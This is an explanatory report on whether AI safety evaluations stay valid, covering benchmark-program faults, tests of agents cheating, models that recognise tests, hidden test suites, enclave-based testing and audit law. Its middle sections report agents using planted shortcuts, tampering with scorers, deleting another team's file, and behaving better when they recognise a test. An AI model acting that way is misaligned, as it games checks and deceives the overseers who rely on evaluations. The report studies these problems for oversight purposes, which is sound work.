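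Another common check edits the items. A change of layout or wording shouldn't affect a model's score much, while reversing the point of a question often should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this check to five safety benchmarks with two small models and recorded the faults they found in their own program. They summarised each result as a ratio of score changes:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\text{change from meaningful edits}|}{\max(|\text{change from layout}|,\ |\text{change from wording}|,\ 0.01)}$$

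A broken program can produce a high ratio that looks like evidence of validity. To score ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, the program looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most items it found neither, so it recorded the same default answer. Layout and wording edits therefore did not change the score. Meaningful edits changed it by 0.2, but only because they changed the answer key. The formula gives a ratio of 20 for these figures, although the score barely depended on how the model judged the text. Li and colleagues had introduced this fault while repairing another.

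Other faults were equally hard to see in the final numbers:

- One kind of layout edit never reached the models on TruthfulQA or on BBQ, a test of social bias, so both benchmarks would have seemed perfectly robust to it.
- A program that extracted TruthfulQA answers from free text could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.
- A score of 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, looked like excellent fairness. The answer key was reversed, and the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.

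A correctly calculated score can still be ambiguous. On BBQ, swapping one demographic group for another left one model's score unchanged. Both a fair model and one that guesses would produce that result, and this model got 34% on three-option questions, about what guessing would give.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose. None could have, because two of the checks were not fully implemented, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks are faulty. One case study also can't show how common such faults are. But an auditor who receives only the final ratio can't detect them, so it is sensible that the main recommendation is to publish a log of every fault, the wrong number it produced and how the repair changed that number.

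### Two tests of cheating

In late 2026 two organisations published tests of how often AI agents cheat, and the results seemed to conflict. *CheatBench* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sets tasks in ten categories and plants an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing a finished solution. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that cheating rates at launch ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The security company Gray Swan then reported a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

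Those two Astra figures probably belong to different versions, since CheatBench appeared in September and Gray Swan's tracker in December. The same problem rules out other comparisons, such as Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 or Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only version named in published results from both tests. It cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks*, and 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's test.

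Part of that 7-point gap could be noise. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes Gray Swan's test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If each scenario has one variant, that makes about 125 runs. The standard error of a 4.1% rate would be about 1.8 points if the runs were independent, and about 4 points if the model always did the same thing in a given scenario.

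The tests also count different behaviour. CheatBench tests whether a model uses a planted shortcut when honest work becomes difficult, and Infobae reports that the tasks don't expressly forbid the shortcut. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file is careless or worse, but it differs from copying an answer, and a model might well do one and not the other.

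CheatBench's overall rate also gives each category equal weight. Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks. The equal-weight average of those two categories is 52.5%, but a user who assigned nine game tasks for every knowledge-work task would see cheating in 14.5% of tasks. A buyer therefore needs the rate for the kind of work it plans to assign.

The setup may also have changed. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 among the models at CheatBench's launch, when every model had a rate of at least 48.2%. IT Brew later reported a rate of 39% for the same version. These two reports of one test differ by at least 9 points, which is more than the two tests differ for Opus 5.5.

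*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models cheated in 33.0% of attempts at cybersecurity tasks under ordinary instructions and in 8.5% under a strict warning that listed forbidden actions. Four models cheated more after being warned. The original score was a poor measure of cybersecurity skill because 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating. Counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

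An earlier audit of the same benchmark found cheating in only 3.4% of successful attempts. The full *Every Model Cheats* paper (2026) reports that its method differs by covering more models and using broader counting rules, which include failed attempts to cheat and searches that only show an intention to find the answer.

The two tests of cheating therefore don't contradict each other on Opus 5.5, but one shared model isn't enough to show that they agree. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety could find out by running both tests on the same ten or more versions, with the same agent software, and comparing the rankings. Even then, a low cheating rate would show only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the testers planted, as *CheatBench* acknowledges, and the agent may have recognised that they were planted.

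### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness threatens validity when a model that recognises a test behaves differently as a result. Suppose model A is honest 80% of the time and never recognises a test. Model B is honest 70% of the time but recognises half of the test items and is always honest on those. The suite gives A a score of 80 and B a score of

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 70 = 85$$

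A gate would keep B, the less honest model in real use. Over many rounds, selection could raise the score without improving honesty, by favouring candidates that recognise more items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that an explicit cue can greatly change a model's score on the same items. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 direct requests from HarmBench. When the notice covered every item, the median rise in estimated ability was 1.69 units, enough to raise a model's chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. Because the notice also included instructions on how to behave, this result doesn't estimate what happens when a model notices a test without help.

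They also tried to detect the change from the answers alone. A model that becomes cautious on only some items tends to pass difficult ones while failing easier ones, which is unlikely under item response theory. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detection rate was 90% when the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% when a trigger phrase switched it on. If 5 models in 100 behaved this way, the check would flag nearly all of them along with nine or ten ordinary models, so only about a third of the flagged models would be ones that behaved this way.

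The check caught only 35% of runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is simply stricter. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability caught 84% of those runs. An auditor can use that comparison only if the earlier score came from ordinary behaviour, because a model that has recognised every test since its release would show no change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they tested models following an instruction, which may be easier to catch than models trained to evade detection.

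Models seem to be recognising tests more often without any such instruction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model already recognised tests without always mentioning it, and concludes that future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI's finding is a reason for concern, but it doesn't justify that much certainty. It also doesn't show how much better the model behaves when it recognises a test, which is what an auditor needs to know.

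Testers could directly measure how much a model's score depends on signs that it is being tested by giving it the same tasks twice and changing only those signs, such as placeholder names or an implausibly convenient file. Suppose the starting model scores 3 points higher with these cues than without them, and the selected candidate scores 12 points higher. Then about 9 points of the candidate's gain over the starting model on the version with cues came from its stronger reaction to them. The estimate would miss the effect of any cue that the testers didn't notice and left in both versions.

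## Hidden, randomised and rotating test suites

Developers can't tune a model to test items they know nothing about. Some evaluators therefore keep their items secret, draw a new random set for each test, or replace old items regularly. These measures solve different problems, and most do not remove the suite-specific gain.

### What each design removes

The table shows which parts of an inflated score each of four designs removes. "Memorised answers" are points a model gains because the test items were in its training data.

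| Design | Memorised answers | Luck with particular items | Suite-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret items of the same kind | Yes | Yes, the first time | No |
| Secret suite of a different kind | Yes | Yes, the first time | Yes, except for quirks that both suites share |
| Random draws from a large pool | Yes, while the pool stays secret | Only if the chosen model gets a new draw | No, if the whole pool is of one kind |
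| Regular replacement | Yes, until the new items leak | Yes, at each replacement | Only if the new items are of a new kind |

In the earlier example of a 12-point gain, secret items of the same kind would remove the 3 points of luck, and a secret suite of a different kind would also remove the 5 suite-specific points.

*Benchmark Contamination* lists five ways a model can get the answers to a test, and keeping the items secret blocks only one of them, training on the items themselves. The model may also have trained on the documents the items came from, on later news that reveals an answer, or on so many tasks with the same pattern that it no longer needs the intended skill. It may also find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. Familiar patterns are probably the biggest worry for behaviour suites. A model that has trained on thousands of conversations in which someone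 offers a bribe for a lie will recognise another one, even if the wording has been kept secret. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) likewise warns that training tasks may closely resemble secret test tasks.

Random draws stop a developer from learning about particular items. The safety benchmark AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts, and two random draws of 200 would share fewer than two prompts on average. But scoring each candidate on a separate draw makes it harder to choose among them, because their errors are then independent. In the earlier example of 150 candidates, this raises the inflation in the best score from 3.8 points to 8.6. A developer should therefore compare candidates on one shared draw and then score the winner on a new one.

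Replacing test items works only if the new items differ substantially from the old ones. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the items' meaning made the benchmark significantly more resistant to contamination across all the test sets. New items can also be harder or easier than the old ones, as the new ImageNet images probably were, so the evaluator has to run some models on both sets to link the scores.

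AILuminate combines several of these designs. Its maker, the consortium MLCommons (2026), runs the tests privately and keeps replacement prompts in reserve, but still expects the benchmark to degrade. MLCommons has also released 1,200 demonstration prompts, so developers can see what kind of prompt to expect.

### Comparing public and secret items

An evaluator who publishes some items and keeps similar ones secret can compare a model's scores on the two sets. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a secret test set, a public validation set and a reserve. The 13 models tested ranked almost identically on the secret and public sets, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and secret sets across 47 model configurations, and no model did suspiciously well on the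 public items.

The results of *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, are harder to interpret. Most models scored higher on its 500 public tasks than on its 500 secret ones, with gaps from −0.8 to 9.6 points. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. The public tasks may be easier, which would explain a gap common to all models but would less readily explain the difference between developers. Chance could explain much of that difference, because the standard error of one model's gap is about 3 points at a pass rate of 60%. *MCP-Atlas* sensibly treats the gaps as a reason to look closer, not as proof of memorisation.

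A small gap is good evidence that a model hasn't memorised the public items, but it can't reveal a suite-specific gain.

### Why uncertainty about a test rewards breadth

Secrecy may also change what developers try to build. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance, but knows only some of those tasks. A task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. The developer cares only about the score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, then the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator tests it.

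Suppose the evaluator publishes a set of honesty tasks that contains no sales conversations. The developer can build model A, which scores 90 on the published tasks and 40 in sales conversations, or model B, which scores 88 and 85. The developer will build A. If sales conversations make up more than about 4% of what matters, society would be better off with B.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can rule this out. The developer chooses a model using only scores within the set, so a different model could always do much better on some very important task outside it. The theorem doesn't imply that every published suite leads to a bad choice, because publishing does no harm if the models with the highest scores on the published tasks are also the best elsewhere.

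Now suppose the evaluator keeps its set secret and draws one task from it at random. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the task is a sales conversation, it expects A to score $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 40 = 80$ and B to score $0.8 \times 88 + 0.2 \times 85 = 87.4$, so it builds B.

This works even if the evaluator has no sales conversations, because only the developer's belief matters. An evaluator can therefore encourage good behaviour on tasks it has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might come up. But it can't encourage work on a problem that neither side knows about. A developer who correctly guesses that the secret suite is narrow will also build A again.

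The evaluator's loss is how much worse for society the developer's model is than the best possible one. Truong and colleagues show that this loss is at most $4B$ times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of the tasks, where $B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The distance ranges from zero, when the beliefs match the true importance exactly, to one, when they have nothing in common.

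### What repeated tests give away

A single random task gives a very noisy score, so a real evaluator would use more tasks and test repeatedly. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees which tasks came up each time and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. If there are $N$ possible tasks and the developer has observed $m$, the loss satisfies

$$\text{loss} \leq 4B\,\frac{m}{m+N}$$

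With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 tasks a round, the developer has seen 200 after 10 rounds. The bound is then $200/1{,}200$, or a sixth, of its ceiling of $4B$. After 50 rounds, it is half the ceiling.

In practice the bound stops being useful much earlier. The loss can't be larger than $B$, so the formula adds no information once $m$ exceeds a third of $N$, which happens in round 17. It is informative only in the first few rounds. After one round, for example, it limits the loss to about 8% of $B$.

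It also depends on strong assumptions about the developer's beliefs. The developer knows every possible task and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' true importance, so there is no loss at first. It then updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the proof gives them as much initial weight as $N$ observed tasks. A developer who held them less firmly would learn faster. With an initial weight of only 100 tasks, the fraction would be $m/(m+100)$, and the bound would reach two-thirds of its ceiling after 10 rounds instead of a sixth. Nobody has measured how firmly real developers hold such beliefs.

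Using more tasks per round makes the score more accurate but reveals more. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 6.7 points with 20 tasks and 3 points with 100. But the bound reaches a sixth of its ceiling after two rounds of 100 tasks, compared with ten rounds of 20.

Drawing new tasks from the same source doesn't solve this, because the developer is learning about the source, not individual tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend changing the source by adding the kinds of task it lacks. An evaluator could find these through reports of failures in use or a review of what the suite covers. For an honesty suite, that would mean adding sales conversations after customers complain about them, instead of writing more questions involving bribes. In the model, such corrections keep the loss from growing and eventually reduce it,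 though some may remain.

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each simulated model divided a fixed budget among eight skills, but the evaluator's tasks covered only four of them. Publishing more of those tasks did not solve this problem, because they all tested the same four skills. With a secret random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own came close to the best result for society. The evaluator did worst when it revealed many tasks and rarely corrected its suite, which is how many public benchmarks operate.

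Corrections may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also note that engineering problems may slow real developers down, so a secret suite could stay useful for longer than the theory suggests.

### A simulated market with hidden benchmarks

Three of the same researchers helped to build a larger simulation, described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026). In it, six AI developers competed for customers and funding over 40 months. Each developer's model had six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each of 13 benchmarks weighted these abilities differently. Language models made the developers' decisions in one set of runs, and fixed rules made them in another.

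They compared five designs:

- Every benchmark was public.
- Eight benchmarks were public, three were partly secret and two were fully secret.
- Every benchmark was partly secret, and the hidden part gave the abilities slightly different weights.
- Every benchmark was fully secret, and the hidden weights differed more.
- Every benchmark kept its public weights, but scores appeared only every three months, as they did for secret benchmarks.

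For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score and how well the model served users who needed similar abilities. When language models made the decisions, making the benchmarks fully secret instead of fully public narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning).

The difference came from the hidden weights. The public version of Clinical Reasoning gives knowledge 65% of the weight, and the hidden version shifts some of that weight to reasoning. The 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the developers had become better at reasoning. A model that scores 70 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge would get 57 with weights of 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, and 60 with equal weights, although it would be no more useful to doctors. On a benchmark that mainly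 measures reasoning, a shift toward equal weights would lower the model's score and could bring it closer to what users experience.

When the hidden benchmarks kept their public weights, each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. Secrecy alone therefore had no consistent effect, and the results show what happens when a secret suite measures a slightly different mix of abilities. An auditor who writes such a suite should check which abilities gain weight, because that change can make the suite easier.

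The simulation also doesn't test the main idea of the evaluation game, that uncertainty leads developers to build broader models. Developers that followed fixed rules couldn't see which benchmarks were secret. In those runs, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities differently rather than from changes in the abilities. Developers run by language models could have responded to secrecy, but Dave and colleagues did not separate the two effects for them.

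They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. They wrote the hidden weights by hand. When they judged the gaps only by users who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Changing the benchmarks at the start also affected the results. In one alternative version with fixed rules, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened.

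### Testing a secret model on secret items

An evaluator who tests a company's model through its ordinary online service has to send the company every prompt. The company may promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't check. The company could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but these are among its most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to keep both sides' secrets using a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test works roughly like this:

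1. One side rents a server with an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any scoring code. Either side can black out parts of its code, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
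4. Each side approves the other's code. The enclave then runs the test and sends the results only to whoever the two sides chose.

In August 2026, Google and several partners reported the first such test of a company's proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material in a 2024 trial.

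AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its pilot test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot shows that the method can work, but because nobody published a safety score, the public cannot use it to judge how safe the model is.

Even with an enclave, both sides still have to trust the chip makers, whose secret keys prove that the chip is genuine and whose lowest-level software outsiders can't inspect. Normally, the chip maker and the cloud company would have to work together to break the protection. In this pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running.

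Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm it matched the published code, and AVERI accepted some proprietary Google code that outsiders couldn't fully inspect or restrict to the approved list. Using another company's cloud would address the concern about Google's dual role, but not the uninspected code. The pilot offers much better protection than sending prompts through an ordinary service, but an evaluator who thought Google might cheat would still have reason to worry.

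The enclave also can't confirm that the uploaded weights are the ones customers will use, unless someone separately compares the two. And it can't prevent a model from recognising a test from the prompts.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. The tested model was small enough to run on a single processor, and larger models will need many enclaves working together.

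### Errors, noise and repeated attempts

Outsiders can't check hidden test items for mistakes. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it could publish specific faults in the tasks because they were public. Most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, are hidden, so it depended on its maker, Epoch AI, to find errors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found some in an internal review. Epoch AI also disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, but only after OpenAI had announced its results on it.

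The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators inspect test items by hand where possible, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination. An outside evaluator can inspect private items only if the suite's owner grants access. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests publishing the procedures behind a test while keeping the live items secret. Replacing items regularly also helps, because the evaluator can publish retired items for others to check, although faulty items may already have affected a decision by then.

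Random draws also make scores harder to compare. With 200 items and pass rates near 70%, if each model gets its own draw, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If both models answer the same items and their errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error is about 2 points. An evaluator who changes the items between tests therefore needs about five times as many items to get the same precision as reusing them.

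Drawing new items for each attempt can even help a weak model pass if the developer may try again. Suppose a certificate requires 75% on 200 random items and a model's true pass rate is 70%. The model has about a 7% chance of passing a single attempt. If the developer makes a trivial change each time and gets 12 attempts with new items, the chance of at least one pass is almost 60%. Reusing the same items would make a lucky pass less likely, but would let the developer learn more about those items from each result.

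Limiting attempts helps in both cases. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes the standard defence against overfitting to a leaderboard as splitting items into public and private sets and limiting the rate of submissions. Adding noise to the results, as in the reusable holdout, further slows learning from them but requires large suites.

None of these measures keeps a hidden suite independent if its findings guide training, as the findings of Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations do. For example, an evaluator might tell a developer only that the model misleads customers about refunds, and the developer might then train it on refund conversations. A higher score on the same suite may mean only that the model has become more honest about refunds. The evaluator would need to test it on other conversations to learn whether it has become more honest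 in general.

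## How external audits use test suites now

Outsiders check AI companies in two main ways. In an *evaluation*, they test a model and report how it behaves. In an *audit of controls*, they examine whether a company has safety procedures and follows them. Behaviour suites matter most in evaluations, but the laws and commitments of 2026 mainly concern audits of controls. An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedures without checking whether its honesty suite still measures honesty.

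### Who tests frontier models

Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance non-profit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models. They negotiate access with each company, and no common rules govern what their reports must contain.

External evaluators often get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

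An evaluator with four days will probably bring an existing suite, since writing and checking new items takes time. The developer may already have used findings from that suite to improve earlier models. A developer can also use findings to fix a model before its release. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, the institute that tested Google's model in a secure enclave, describes this as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. The last score in that cycle is independent only if the evaluator uses new items.

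Longer access can come with closer ties to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could in principle see how often developers had used a suite, which an evaluator with four days of access could not. But Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

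METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no direct payment from AI companies. However, it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but doesn't give METR more bargaining power with the companies.

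### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, form internal teams to check the monitoring, and hire an independent external auditor to assess it. A committee of each company's board would receive the reports.

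Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does allow this difference.

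According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

The auditors' task is also unclear. The accord describes an auditor who assesses controls, but the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says that the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring safety would involve testing the model, whereas assessing controls might only mean confirming that the company ran its own tests.

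Companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their public disclosures. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

The federal government also has a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release. In August the White House had no plans to publish its evaluation framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so the public can't tell which tests it relies on. In October Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

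### Audit duties in Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflict of interest, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

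The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and with its own published safety framework. Suppose the framework requires a score of at least 90% on a refusal suite before any release. A developer could use that suite to choose among 150 candidates, release one that scored 91%, and pass the audit, even if the model would score 84% on fresh items. An auditor with the right expertise might object, but the developer would have met the requirement in its framework.

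TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the law would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Checking a framework avoids some of that subjectivity because the developer chooses the criteria, but it makes the audit less informative.

WTOP News also reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California. Similarly, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says both states' laws generally require developers to assess and disclose risks.

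Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to undergo audits. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as *independent verification organisations*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as an examination of the AI system or model itself. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers a company's internal controls, processes and systems.

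Test suites enter the California scheme in one place, the application for designation, where an organisation must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The state could use them to ask applicants how they will deal with suites that a developer has already used for selection.

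The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, NPR reports. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

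None of the audit duties described here covers how often the developer used a suite during development. Neither SB 813 nor Mondaq's list of required contents for a California audit report, which includes the audit's scope, results and limitations, mentions this. National Law Review's account of the Illinois audit mentions compliance and internal controls but not a test's history, and the EU Act's duty to evaluate is too general to cover that history. An auditor may still ask, but a developer who refuses to answer would not clearly be breaking any of these rules.

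### Reports and certificates

The table shows what each arrangement produces.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Compulsory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations by groups such as METR and SecureBio | A model's behaviour or abilities | No | A report, sometimes public |
| White House accord | A company's safety controls | No | Reports to a board committee |
| Illinois law | Legal compliance, including with the company's own framework | Yes, yearly from 2028 | An audit report, with a redacted public version |
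| California laws | Controls needed to comply with state law | No, but auditors must register | A signed audit report |
| EU AI Act | A model's risks, if the developer hires an evaluator | No, but the developer must evaluate the model | Evaluation results |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | No | A certificate, with retests every quarter |

Only the last of these arrangements produces a certificate for an AI product. AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Desai describes a new offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data. Quarterly retests can catch changes in an agent, but reusing the same test items each time would let the agent's maker adapt to them.

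California's designation is also a kind of certificate, but for the auditor. SB 813 requires the state to say publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model. A buyer who sees that a designated organisation has audited a developer would still have to read the report to learn what the audit covered. None of these arrangements certifies that a frontier model is safe, and none requires official approval before release the way medical-device law does.

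### What the makers of safety suites expect

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, social bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each.

The five expected developers to use safety benchmarks for hill-climbing, measuring progress and comparing models across the industry. One also hoped that benchmarks could hold developers accountable independently of their own model development, and suggested using them to implement government regulations. These uses conflict when they involve the same benchmark, because it is no longer an independent check once a developer has hill-climbed on it.

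Benchmark makers often didn't know which of these uses had happened. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference but couldn't say whether any company had adopted it. So the maker of a public suite can't tell an auditor how often a developer used it. The developer has to supply that record, unless the suite runs only on a server whose owner logs every test.

Those who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks. They relied on people trying to provoke bad behaviour, records of real use and user complaints, and they changed these tests constantly. These tests may give a company a better idea of how its model behaves, but outsiders rarely see them. An auditor who looks only at published benchmark scores could therefore miss the evidence the company considers most useful.

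Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. This person estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts, believing that a prompt is valid only until someone else has seen it. The other four hadn't changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of any sign that people were using their work.

The participants understood the risks, though. When interviewers asked about changes in what counts as harmful, they kept returning to leaked items, Goodhart's law and scores too high to distinguish models. Poor maintenance therefore seems to come more from weak incentives than from ignorance. Regulators who want to rely on a public suite may have to pay someone to maintain it.

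A new version of a suite also needs people to agree on the right answers. The participant who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so the project needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another participant thought some disagreement was inherent to safety, because ideas about harmful stereotypes differ between countries. If a suite's makers settle on one answer in such cases, its score will partly reflect whose judgement they chose.

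The five interviews are evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show how many benchmarks have them. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and social media, and people may describe their work in a flattering way.

### Licensed auditors and the credit-rating objection

Supporters of independent verification organisations want to separate technical questions from political ones. Elected governments would decide what outcomes AI developers must achieve, and licensed private experts would work out how to measure them. Freedman argues that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. Competition between the organisations should reward those that develop better tests, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to secure the required outcomes. Developers would join voluntarily, in return for partial protection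 from some legal liability.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023. In their version, the private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer, so it could respond to bad behaviour without having to drop a paying client.

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that competition would reward lenient auditors. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. The agencies had government approval, much as verification organisations would.

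Scholl adds that buyers may not demand strict audits. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would destroy their own property. A company that buys an AI system may bear only a small part of the harm if the system fails, so it may prefer a supplier that spends less on safety. The objection therefore applies even if every buyer can read and understand the audit reports.

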